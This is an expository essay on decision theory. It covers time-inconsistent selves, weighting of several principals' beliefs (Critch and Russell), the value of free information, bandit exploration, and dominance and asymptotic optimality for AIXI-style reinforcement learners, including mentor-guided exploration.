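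The first answer is right about the decision on day 0. Given what the agent will do on day 10, refusing the lock would leave the day-0 self with 5 instead of 7. The second answer is about the whole series of choices, which is what dominance compares in the theorem. However, it gives the day-10 self no reason to wait. That self prefers 7.5 to 7, so it would promise to wait if this kept the day-0 self from accepting the lock. But once day 10 arrives without a lock, it does better by breaking the promise and taking the 10.

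### Selves in place of states

Strotz writes that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compares them to a family of brothers who live off an estate. The oldest living brother controls the income, and each year he dies and the next oldest takes over. The current head of the family may favour some brothers heavily because he knows that his successor will have other favourites. Strotz concludes that it is unclear what it means to respect a person's choices when that person's selves at different times disagree.

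The theorem suggests handling the disagreement by treating selves as it treats states. Each plan becomes a point with one coordinate for each self. If no other plan or mixture dominates a plan across selves, the separating argument supplies weights for which the plan maximises the weighted sum of the selves' utilities. In the example, if the day-0 self has weight w and the day-10 self has weight 1 − w, taking the 10 is worth 10 − 5w, waiting without a lock is worth 7.5, and accepting the lock is worth 7. Waiting is therefore best if w is at least one half, taking the 10 is best if w is at most one half, and accepting the lock is never best.

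The weighted sum may not match the preferences of any self. The day-0 self values payments on days 10 and 11 equally, while the day-10 self values the later payment half as much. If the two selves get equal weight, the sum values a payment on day 11 two thirds as much as the same payment on day 10. An agent who maximizes this sum would choose 16 on day 11 over 10 on day 10, but would choose 10 on day 10 over 14 on day 11. The day-0 self would choose the later payment in both cases, and the day-10 self would choose the earlier one in both.

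| Plan for the two offers | Total value on day 0 | Total value on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for both | 15 | 15 |
| Take both 10s | 10 | 20 |
| Wait for the 16 only | 13 | 18 |
| Wait for the 14 only | 12 | 17 |

If both selves get equal weight, the best plan is to wait for the 16 only. This plan is undominated, but neither self would have chosen it, since the day-0 self would wait for both and the day-10 self would take both 10s. Waiting for the 14 only is dominated.

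Like the theorem's prior, the weights also depend on the scales of the utilities.

The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about different people. As *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* explains, the theorem assumes that expected utility describes both what is better for each person and what is better overall. It also assumes that if one situation is better than another for someone and worse for nobody, it is better overall. Overall utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities. The dominance argument, which *Complete Class* sets out for groups, does not start by assuming an overall utility, but its weights, like the priors, may differ from one problem to the next.

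In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) also combines the utilities of different selves by weighted averages, but asks which weights a person should use. In the blog post *Choosing for changing selves I*, he describes someone deciding whether to become a parent as choosing for a collective of past, present and future selves. Future selves get some weight because the decision affects them, and past selves get some because their sacrifices may have put the person in their current position. These reasons don't follow from dominance, which is compatible with very unequal weights.

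Strotz's practical suggestion, which bears on the weights, is to trust a person's judgement about how to divide resources between future dates, provided none of the dates is close. In his example, Mr Smith today is probably as well placed as anyone to compare the Mr Smith of 1960 with the Mr Smith of 1970. In the choice between 10 and 15, this favours the preference of the day-0 self, which is to wait.

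The comparison between selves and states fails when a choice affects which selves there will be, because a state is by definition something the agent cannot influence. One of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. If we list both of her possible later selves, we have to decide whether a self that never exists should count.

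### Parties with different beliefs

Harsanyi's weights are fixed because his theorem assumes that everyone has the same beliefs. The earlier section on Bayesian updating mentioned Andrew Critch's result for groups without shared beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves it for an agent that acts for several principals, such as a robot that two people own. Each principal i has a utility function Uᵢ and probabilities Pᵢ for what the agent will observe. A plan is called Pareto-optimal if it is undominated when principals take the place of states.

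For any such plan there are starting weights wᵢ with the following property. After the observations o₁, …, oₜ and the earlier actions a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, the next action a maximises

Σ wᵢ · Pᵢ(o₁, …, oₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) · Eᵢ[Uᵢ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a],

where the sum runs over the principals and Eᵢ is the expectation under principal i's beliefs, assuming that the agent follows the plan after a. The first two factors together are the principal's updated weight.

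To prove this, Critch and Russell imagine a lottery that selects principal i with probability wᵢ. Events then occur with the probabilities that the selected principal assigns them, and only that principal's utility counts. A plan's expected utility in this imaginary problem equals the weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, so the Pareto-optimal plan is Bayes-optimal there. After some observations, the posterior probability that the lottery selected principal i is proportional to wᵢ times the probability i assigned to those observations. If all principals have the same beliefs, these posterior probabilities stay equal to the wᵢ, and we recover Harsanyi's fixed weights.

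The published statements need two corrections. Critch and Russell allow zero weights, but a plan that gives a principal no weight may harm that principal without benefiting anyone, and such a plan is not Pareto-optimal by their definition. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) avoids this by rejecting a plan only if another is strictly better for every principal. Both papers also claim that a Pareto-optimal plan must satisfy the formula after every history, but, as with a single agent, it can prescribe anything at off-plan points.

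Both papers illustrate the theorem with a robot that must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will see a green one. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects a utility of 27, compared with 20 from an equal split.

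No fixed weights lead to this plan. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. Outside this range, it always gives the whole cake to the same person. At the boundaries, the robot can use the colour to break ties, but this still does not give both people 27. If the weights start equal and can shift, seeing red raises Alice's weight to 0.9, so she gets the whole cake.

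Alice and Bob both expect to gain only because they disagree. Under any single probability for red, their expected utilities from the bet add up to 30, while an equal split gives them 40, so at least one of them does worse than with half a cake. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In the NIPS reviews of the 2018 paper, one referee doubts that people would agree to such a plan, since they often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal but unfair one. The referee adds that people may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough.

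Desai and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated grid with two goals. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move had a 20 per cent chance of going astray. When every move did succeed, the agent first headed for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. By then, the second principal's weight relative to the first's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent, of its starting value. The second principal's estimate of future rewards fell sharply when the agent turned.

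Desai and colleagues warn that a losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation at this point. Both principals found the plan attractive at the start, but it requires the loser to honour a lost bet, much as a resolute agent carries out a plan it no longer likes.

For the selves of one person, the weights shift only if the selves would draw different conclusions from the same evidence. A later self that has only learned more has the same prior, so the weights stay fixed. If their priors differ, the later self can easily refuse to honour a bet it lost, because it chooses the actions.

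### Learning and changes of taste

The theorem covers cases in which a person's valuation changes but the payoff function does not. Suppose someone thinks an unfamiliar dish is equally likely to be worth 8 or 0 to them, and so values it at 4. After tasting it, they value it at either 8 or 0. Whether they like the dish was already part of the state, and the payoff in each state has not changed. Someone who planned to order it again only if they liked it will still want to follow that plan.

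We can tell learning from a change of taste by asking whether the earlier self would make the later self's choice if it had the later self's information. In the choice between 10 and 15 it would not, because the agent learns nothing between day 0 and day 10. Strotz's consumer likewise drops yesterday's plan because the discount function has moved forward in time, not because his tastes surprised him or he learned something new about the future.

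In *"Bayes' Theorem" for Utility*, Tesfatsion (1976) proposes a rule that revises the value of each policy directly, without updating probabilities. For example, a trader who orders perishable stock every period observes demand, calculates the profit each order size would have made, and adds it to that order size's previous value. The ranking of order sizes changes, but the trader still aims to make a profit, so this is still a form of learning.

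The distinction is harder to apply to what philosophers call transformative experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* separates learning what something is like from a change in core preferences, and notes that falling in love for the first time can involve both. Someone who cannot know in advance what an experience is like may be unable to assign it a payoff. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that if a person cannot even in principle work out which option has the highest expected value, an AI system's help does not make a rational decision possible.

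In *Transformative Choices*, Chang distinguishes preference changes caused by the choice itself from those caused by a later event, such as an experience that follows from the choice. Chang argues that changes caused by later events pose no difficulty for standard approaches to rational choice. This is plausible if the person makes only one decision and already knows which self's values should guide it. But if the changed self will make further decisions, the earlier self faces Strotz's problem whatever caused the change.

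### Changes the earlier self endorses

Two of Pettigrew's other characters foresee a change in their values but have different attitudes to it. Giang values seriousness and sees no point in frivolity, but would like to become a little less serious. He expects this to happen if he spends more time with his friend Gail. Fernando can make a binding pledge to give 10 per cent of his pension to charity. He now wants to make it, but expects that after retiring he will prefer to give the money to his children.

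Fernando's pledge works like the lock in the earlier example, and it makes sense if he regards his later preference as a change for the worse. If he saw the change as an improvement, as Giang would see his own, he would have a reason to leave the decision to his later self. Likewise, if the agent on day 0 wanted the choice between the 10 and the 15 to follow its day-10 valuation, it would have no reason to pay for a lock. So two people can foresee the same change in their preferences and reasonably make different plans.

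Approval by the later self is weaker evidence that a change is good, because the choice may have produced that approval. Pettigrew's Deborah wants a child but has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around the age of forty. If she waits three months, this risk disappears. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child too much to exchange it for the healthy child she could have had. Today's Deborah prefers to wait, while the Deborah who conceived now would be glad that she did. Neither plan dominates the other, so the answer depends entirely on how much weight each self receives.

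Pettigrew takes up a similar problem about nudges, which steer people's choices without restricting them. By one test, a nudge is legitimate if the person approves of it afterwards. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein object that the person may approve only because the nudge changed their values. Pettigrew (2021) notes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that our values can change through outside forces, from within, or for no particular reason. Someone might reasonably give less weight to a later self whose values other people had shaped for their own purposes. But dominance depends only on how well each plan does by each self's values, so we cannot use it to decide when the origin of those values is a reason to discount them.

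## Exploration and irreversible mistakes

An agent whose preferences never change still has to decide how much to learn before it acts. In Wald's sampling problems, each observation added a fixed amount to the agent's loss and otherwise affected only its beliefs. But often an agent can learn about an option only by taking it, and doing so may cause lasting damage. Undominated plans can handle this risk in very different ways, and if enough environments are possible, every plan is undominated.

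### Free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that a Bayesian never expects to lose by making a free observation before acting. If the agent acts at once, the highest expected utility it can achieve is

max over a of Σ P(x) · E[u(a) | x],

where the sum runs over the possible observations x, and E[u(a) | x] is the expected utility of action a under the posterior after x. The sum is just the ordinary expected utility of a, split up by what the agent would have observed. If the agent observes before it acts, it expects

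Σ P(x) · max over a of E[u(a) | x].

An agent that looks at the observation x before acting can choose the best action for each x, so for every x it does at least as well as an agent that acts at once and has to use the same action whatever x is. The two do equally well overall only if a single action is best after every observation that has positive probability.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise its citizens' total income. If it can give each US state the tax regime that works best there, total income is at least as high as under any single national regime.

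In the Lake District walk, with even odds of rain, acting at once was worth 12.5 and buying the forecast for 1 was worth 13. Deciding with a free forecast would be worth 14, which is 1.5 more than acting at once, so the walker should pay up to 1.5 for the forecast.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms traces the idea to two unpublished manuscript pages by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s. Each action's expected utility, plotted against the probability of rain, is a straight line, and the highest line at each probability forms a convex curve. An observation can raise or lower the agent's probability, but the average of the possible new probabilities equals the present one. Because the curve is convex, its average value over those new probabilities is never below its value at the present probability. In Ramsey's version, the agent can adjust its action continuously, so the curve bends everywhere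 and any relevant observation has positive value.

Dominance is a weaker test than Good's theorem, which starts from a given prior. Following the free forecast yields 9 in rain and 19 in dry weather, while always taking the coat yields 10 in rain and 15 in dry weather, so neither plan dominates the other. Always taking the coat without looking at the forecast is undominated, and it is the best plan for anyone whose prior for rain is at least 0.8. Following the forecast does dominate deciding by the toss of a fair coin, which yields 7.5 in rain and 17.5 in dry weather. If the forecast were never wrong, following it would yield 10 in rain and 20 in dry weather and would dominate every plan that ignores it.

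### When looking does harm

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, regards the general claim as clearly false and examines the presuppositions of the proof. Skyrms makes several of these explicit, including that observing must not change the state or the actions available later. Costello violates this condition in a film that Skyrms cites. He has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, so it can't be used later.

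The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action by its present standards. Someone who expects a captor to make them believe the opposite of whatever they observe should not look. An agent that foresees a change in its preferences may also have reason not to look, since its later self may use the information for other ends. The agent must maximise expected utility as well. The worst-case agent with Ellsberg's preferences does not, and it would pay not to hear whether the ball was yellow.

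A further premise is that the agent's choice is not evidence about the state. This fails in Newcomb's problem, where a visible box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the agent may look inside the opaque box for free before choosing. Evidential decision theory values an action by the outcome the agent should expect, given that it takes that action. An agent that follows this theory expects that, if it looked, it would take both boxes whatever it saw. Looking would therefore be evidence that the opaque box is empty, so the agent refuses to look.

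Ahmed and Salow focus on evidence that does not form a partition, like the siren whose silence the walker failed to notice. Suppose the hand of an unmarked clock points in one of 60 equally likely directions, numbered 0 to 59, and a glance reveals the direction only to within one step. If the hand points to 53, the agent learns that the number is 52, 53 or 54. It does not learn that this is exactly what its evidence is. If it did, it could work out that the number is 53. Two of the three numbers are even, so the agent gives an even number a probability of 2/3. Similarly, whenever the hand points to an even number, the agent gives an odd number a probability of 2/3.

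The agent can now bet on odd or even, at 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it wins. It declines both bets if it doesn't look, but after looking it always buys the losing one. Looking and then maximising expected utility therefore loses 60 cents in all 60 states, so not looking dominates this plan.

Many philosophers would reply that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow answer that Good's theorem is not a platitude if it depends on this disputed claim about perception. The example also depends on the exact probabilities. If the glance left a probability of 0.8 on the true number and 0.1 on each neighbour, the agent would buy the winning bet, and looking would be a good idea.

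Skyrms shows that the theorem assumes very little about how the agent learns. It is enough that the agent trusts its future beliefs, meaning that, conditional on later giving a proposition some probability, it gives the proposition that same probability now. The agent with the clock cannot trust its future beliefs in this way, because if it will later give a probability of 2/3 to the number being even, the number is certain to be odd.

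### Learning by trying

Good's theorem does not apply when the agent has to give something up to learn. Suppose a safe option yields 0.5 in every round. An untried option yields 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and its success rate is either 0.2 or 0.7, with equal probability. A first try succeeds with probability 0.45, so its expected payoff is 0.05 lower than the safe option's. After a success, the probability that the next try succeeds is 0.589, and the agent should try again. After a failure, that probability is 0.336, and the agent should return to the safe option.

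With two rounds, trying first is worth

0.45 + 0.45 × 0.589 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.990,

which is slightly less than the 1 that the agent gets by staying safe. With three rounds, the agent can make more use of a success, and trying first is worth 1.533, compared with 1.5. (If a failure follows the first success, the chance of success drops to 0.484 and the agent plays safe in the last round.) The table gives the expected payoffs of the best plan that starts with a try.

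| Rounds | Staying safe | Trying, if the rate is 0.2 | Trying, if the rate is 0.7 | Trying, at even odds | Trying is better if the prior for 0.7 is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.64 | 1.34 | 0.990 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.128 | 1.938 | 1.533 | 0.46 |

Over three rounds, trying yields (1.128, 1.938) in the two states and staying safe yields (1.5, 1.5), so neither plan dominates the other. Never trying is undominated for any number of rounds, because if the success rate is 0.2, each try yields 0.3 less on average than staying safe, and any plan that might include a try does worse in that state.

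The complete class theorem therefore implies that never trying is optimal under some full-support prior. With 100 rounds, one such prior gives the higher rate a probability of 1 per cent. The first try then has an expected loss of 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.297, while the expected gain from finding a better option is at most 0.01 × 100 × 0.2 = 0.2. If the rate is really 0.7, this agent forgoes 20 on average and never sees evidence of its mistake.

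### Giving up on the better option

An agent can also explore, update correctly and still end up permanently with the worse option. Suppose the rounds continue forever and each counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Always choosing the safe option is then worth 5. If the agent gives the new option even odds of being better, trying it once and sticking with it only if it succeeds is worth 5.31, so the agent starts by trying it.

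If the first two tries both fail, the probability of the higher rate falls to 0.123. The rate is then low with probability 0.877, in which case another try loses 0.3 on average, so the possibility of a low rate adds an expected loss of 0.877 × 0.3, or 0.263. If the rate is high, the agent can gain at most 0.2 per round, or 2 in total, which adds an expected gain of no more than 0.123 × 2, or 0.247. The loss is larger than the gain, so the agent switches to the safe option by this point at the latest. The safe option gives no information about the other one, so the agent's beliefs stay the same and it never switches back. If the success rate is 0.7, the agent permanently switches to the safe option with a probability of at least 0.3², or 9 per cent.

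Problems of this kind are called bandit problems, after the slang term for a slot machine. Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a seller who experiments optimally with a finite set of prices may never learn the true demand. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) studies a more general problem in which an agent may give up reward now for information that raises its reward later. Under general conditions, the agent's beliefs settle down, and the best plan leads them to the truth in some cases but not in others.

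This result depends on the agent facing much the same problem every time. *Bayesian Economist ... Bayesian Agents I* (El-Gamal and Sundaram, 1993) shows that under mild conditions, enough variation in the problem over time prevents incomplete learning. Suppose the safe option pays only 0.1 in one round out of ten, chosen at random. The agent then uses the other option in those rounds, since even the lower of its possible success rates is better than 0.1, and eventually learns the true rate.

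If an agent discounts at a constant rate and its options are independent, it can follow the best plan without comparing every possible sequence of tries. In each round, it uses the option with the highest Gittins index. An option's index is the guaranteed payment per round that would make the agent indifferent between taking the payment for ever and being free to try the option first. In the example, the untried option has an index of at least 0.56, although its first try succeeds with a probability of only 0.45. The difference is the value of what the agent may learn. *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (Wang, 2023) proves that the method still works when the rewards are not independent, as long as the information about them satisfies a weaker condition of conditional independence.

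A Bayesian who follows the index explores optimally given its prior, but the index doesn't protect against a bad prior or an unlucky start. The agent that gives up after two failures maximises expected utility under a full-support prior, so its plan is undominated.

### Every plan is undominated

In a bandit problem, the options remain available, so an agent that has stopped exploring can always start again. Other mistakes are permanent, as when a robot drives off a cliff and can't go back to take another route.

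Reinforcement learning describes such problems in a general form. In each round the agent acts and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment specifies the probabilities of the next observation and reward after every possible history. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so environments take the place of states. A trap is a part of an environment that the agent can enter but never leave.

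If the agent knows nothing about its environment, it seems sensible to rule out as little as possible. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, is a Bayesian whose prior gives positive probability to every environment that a computer program can describe. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that agents of this kind are undominated, which he called a necessary condition for an optimal agent. As in finite problems, the proof is that a dominating plan would have higher expected utility under the prior.

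The result turned out to be no achievement. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that every plan is undominated over the class of all computable environments. For any plan and any rival that might dominate it, they construct an environment in which the rival does worse:

1. Find the earliest history at which the plan and the rival take different actions.
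2. Let the environment produce the observations and rewards that lead to this history.
3. If the agent then takes the action in the plan, let it receive a reward of 1 in every later round. If it takes any other action, let it receive 0 in every later round.

The plan and its rival earn the same until they separate. After that, the plan earns the maximum and the rival earns nothing, so the rival doesn't dominate the plan. (If the agent doesn't care about rewards after that point, the two are equally good in every environment.) The environment is computable even if the plan is not, because a program needs to store only one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call it a "buddy environment" of the plan. The argument also works against random mixtures if we use the earliest history at which the mixture has some chance of departing from the plan.

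An agent that never does anything is undominated, because any rival that acts does worse in some computable environment. If a rival waits ten rounds and then presses a button, for example, there is a computable environment where pressing the button in round eleven ends all rewards and leaving it alone brings the maximum reward forever. If the rival waits until round twelve, there is a similar environment where pressing the button in that round ends all rewards. Pressing the button at random is also undominated, and so is repeating an action that has failed a million times.

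No plan is dominated over this class, so knowing that a plan is undominated does not distinguish it from any other. The complete class theorem was informative in finite problems because we could discard the dominated plans. Here we can discard none, so the only complete class is the set of all plans. The fine-grained states in the walk had a similar effect on a smaller scale.

A smaller class of environments does not necessarily help. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the theorem for a narrower definition of computable environments and notes that each environment used in the proof has only finitely many internal states. Any class that includes these environments has the same problem.

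### A prior that forbids exploration

Requiring the agent to be Bayesian with a full-support prior also does not help much. For any computable plan, Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior. This prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the plan, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. It spreads the remaining weight over all computable environments.

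Suppose the agent assigns the special environment a probability of about 0.99. An agent that follows the plan never tests the threat, so this probability stays the same. The agent expects at most 0.01 from departing from the plan, because it assigns a probability of 0.99 to getting nothing if it does. It therefore keeps to the plan as long as it expects more than 0.01 from following it. In Leike and Hutter's example, the plan predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly. An AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior would keep following this plan, although random guessing would get half the bits right.

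One could object that such priors are contrived. AIXI's prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and a program's length depends on the programming language. The dogmatic prior corresponds to a strange language in which the threat has a very short description. Leike and Hutter agree that this language is unnatural, but know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could count a language as natural only if a short program translates between it and some reference language, but then someone has to choose the reference language.

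### Environments one can recover from

Excluding traps is one way to give the agent a meaningful guarantee. In an ergodic environment, the agent can always get from any situation to any other by following some plan, so no mistake is permanent. Leike and Hutter cite a theorem by Hutter that, in a standard class of ergodic environments, a Bayes-optimal agent's future rewards approach the best possible if the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes.

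The extending horizon matters because an agent with a fixed discount factor of 0.9 gives the next seven rounds more total weight than all later ones. The environment in Leike and Hutter's proof could therefore give rewards of 1 or 0 for seven rounds and then start afresh. The agent could recover from any mistake, but the rival would still do worse than the plan. Every plan for such an agent is therefore still undominated over the class of all recoverable environments. Excluding traps does not make dominance useful for choosing between plans, though it makes other guarantees possible.

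The guarantee doesn't cover dangerous environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, write that much of reinforcement learning assumes every mistake is reversible. A method designed for one kind of random noise may do only slightly worse on another kind, but a method that assumes every mistake is reversible can fail catastrophically when some are not.

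### Regret

Regret, in this literature, is the difference between what the agent earns and what it would have earned if it had known the true environment from the beginning. A common standard requires regret per round to approach zero in every environment in the class. This standard excludes some plans that dominance allows. In the bandit example, an agent that never tries the new option has regret of 0.2 per round if the success rate is 0.7. With the same success rate, the agent that gives up after two failures has expected long-run regret of at least 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.018 per round.

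To meet the standard, the agent must never stop trying the new option, though it can try it more and more rarely. Any fixed limit on the number of tries leaves some chance that bad luck will make the agent abandon the better option for good. The agent must therefore keep making tries that a discounting Bayesian would consider wasteful.

No plan can meet the standard in environments with traps. Suppose the agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 for ever and the other to 0 for ever, and nothing indicates which is which. If the agent takes the left door with probability p, its expected regret per round is p when the left door is the bad one and 1 − p when the right door is. Whatever p is, one of these is at least one half. The agent could not have done any better, but it still incurs regret for bad luck because the criterion compares it with someone who knew which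 door was good. Cohen and colleagues also point out that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments are known to fall into traps in environments that have them.

### Exploring for ever

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker standard under which past mistakes don't count against the agent. After each history, it compares the agent's expected future reward with the best achievable from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, this difference shrinks to zero with probability one. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the difference averaged over time does so. An agent that has walked through the bad door meets the standard, since no agent could do better from there. Leike and Hutter take this as a reason to doubt that asymptotic optimality is a good criterion.

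Some agents do meet it, including one that uses Thompson sampling. This agent draws an environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Leike and Hutter list the strong form as impossible, but Cohen and colleagues report that a newer agent called Inq achieves it with a constant discount rate. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

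AIXI, however, is not asymptotically optimal, because it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other has an even chance of never giving any reward; otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. Exploring in the first round is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for not exploring, on a scale where the maximum is 1. But if the agent explores in round 100 and gets nothing, the probability that this action will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent never explores again.

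An asymptotically optimal agent cannot stop exploring like this. Cohen and colleagues prove that it must try everything infinitely often, unless the true environment offers near-maximal rewards for ever. Suppose the agent tried some course of action only finitely often, although it kept having the opportunity. Then some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but would give the maximum reward for ever after one more attempt. The agent would do badly in that environment, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The only reason to consider this environment is that the evidence cannot rule it out, as with the environments that protect a plan from its rivals.

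A strongly asymptotically optimal agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability one. If it keeps getting opportunities to do something with at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, it will take them again and again. After 500 such attempts, its chance of survival is below 0.7 per cent, and that chance approaches zero as the attempts continue. The agent can escape this only if the opportunities eventually stop. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that position incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. If the agent is only weakly asymptotically optimal, the opportunities may continue, but they must become rare for it to survive.

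One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider AIXI's decision to stop exploring reasonable.

They propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next actions. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

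Mentee needs a mentor who does not make fatal mistakes, and it is not guaranteed to find anything better than the mentor's behaviour. Cohen and colleagues also discuss letting a human veto dangerous actions, which they consider a better solution if the human can recognise those actions. But a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed it.

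### When the true environment is not on the list

Dominance and Bayes-optimality are both relative to a list of possible environments. If the true one is missing, an agent can go wrong even with a great deal of evidence. Suppose the untried option in the bandit example has a true success rate of 0.48, but the agent considers only 0.2 and 0.7. If 480 of 1,000 tries succeed, the evidence favours 0.7 over 0.2 by more than 10³⁹ to 1, because 0.2 fits the record even worse. The agent becomes practically certain that the option is better than the safe one, although it is slightly worse. The agent could notice the problem only by checking whether any environment on its list fits the data, which Bayesian updating within the list does not do.

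Missing a trap can do far more harm. Suppose the option does succeed 70 per cent of the time, but each use also has a 1 per cent chance of ending all later payoffs. Over 1,000 rounds, always using it yields about 70 on average, while the safe option yields 500. An agent that has not considered this possibility gets no warning, because it can observe the danger only when the payoffs end.

We could add the trap to the list, along with other dangers we think of, but each addition can only make it harder for one plan to dominate another. If we include all computable environments, no plan is dominated at all. Even then, the true environment may not be on the list. For example, AIXI is not computable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI may not be on the list that the first one uses.

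## Utilities that do not split across branches or periods

The argument for Bayesian updating assumed that utility is separable, meaning that the value added by what the agent does after one observation doesn't depend on what it would do after another. The complete class theorem doesn't require separability, only an expected payoff for every plan in every state. Separability can fail because the value of one period depends on earlier periods, because the agent cares how its payoffs vary across branches, or because the payoff on one branch depends on what the agent would have done on another. The first kind of failure causes few problems, but the other two can make the agent want to abandon its best plan.

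### Values that depend on the whole history

People often judge a series of experiences as a whole. A favourite dish is worth less on the fifth evening in a row, and someone may judge a holiday by its best or its worst day. Suppose an agent judges a pair of days by the better of the two. The first day is worth 5 or 1, with equal probability. For the second day, the agent chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 6. The table gives the expected value of the two days together.

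| First day | Take the sure 4 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.5 |

Considered alone, the sure 4 is better than the gamble, which averages 3. But after a first day worth 5, a 4 adds nothing, while the gamble may still produce a better day. The best plan is to gamble after a 5 and take the sure 4 after a 1. This plan is worth 4.75, compared with 4.5 for making the same choice in both cases.

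Folding back finds this plan if the agent keeps track of its best day so far. The earlier proof that planning and choosing step by step agree put payoffs at the ends of the tree and didn't assume that a payoff is a sum over periods, so the result still holds, as does the complete class theorem. The agent only loses the option of solving the problem by choosing each day's action without looking at earlier days. How much it has to remember depends on its preferences. One number is enough for the best day, but someone who never wants to eat the same dinner twice needs a list of every dinner so far.

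### When rewards add up

Reinforcement learning usually represents a goal as a sum of rewards over time. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected value of such a sum. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out what conditions preferences must meet for this to be true.

If an agent's preferences between lotteries over histories are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy independence, there is a utility function u whose expected value represents them. We can define the reward for an experience as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. For an agent that cares only about its best day, days worth 5, 3 and 8 bring rewards of 5, 0 and 3. However, such a reward can depend on everything that has happened, whereas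 reinforcement learning normally uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest experience.

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires that for every experience t there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any two continuations A and B,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

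An experience may shrink the differences between what can follow it, but it must shrink all of them by the same factor. The five axioms hold exactly when there is a Markov reward r with

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every continuation h. If γ is always 1, utility is a plain sum of rewards. If it is a constant below 1, the agent discounts at a constant rate. If γ(t) is 0, nothing after t counts, as at the end of a game.

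The agent that cares about its best day violates the fifth axiom. Continuations with best days of 8 and 6 still differ in value by 2 after a day worth 5, so the factor for that day would have to be 1. But continuations with best days of 4 and 2, which also differ by 2, are equally good after a day worth 5, so the factor would have to be 0.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), by Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh, starts from a similar condition, that preferences are memoryless. This means that putting the same experience t before two continuations never changes which is better. The utility of a continuation h and the utility of "t, then h" therefore rank all lotteries over h in the same way. Utility functions that rank lotteries the same way can differ only in their zero point and unit, so the utility of "t, then h" equals the utility of h times a positive number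 γ(t), plus a constant r(t).

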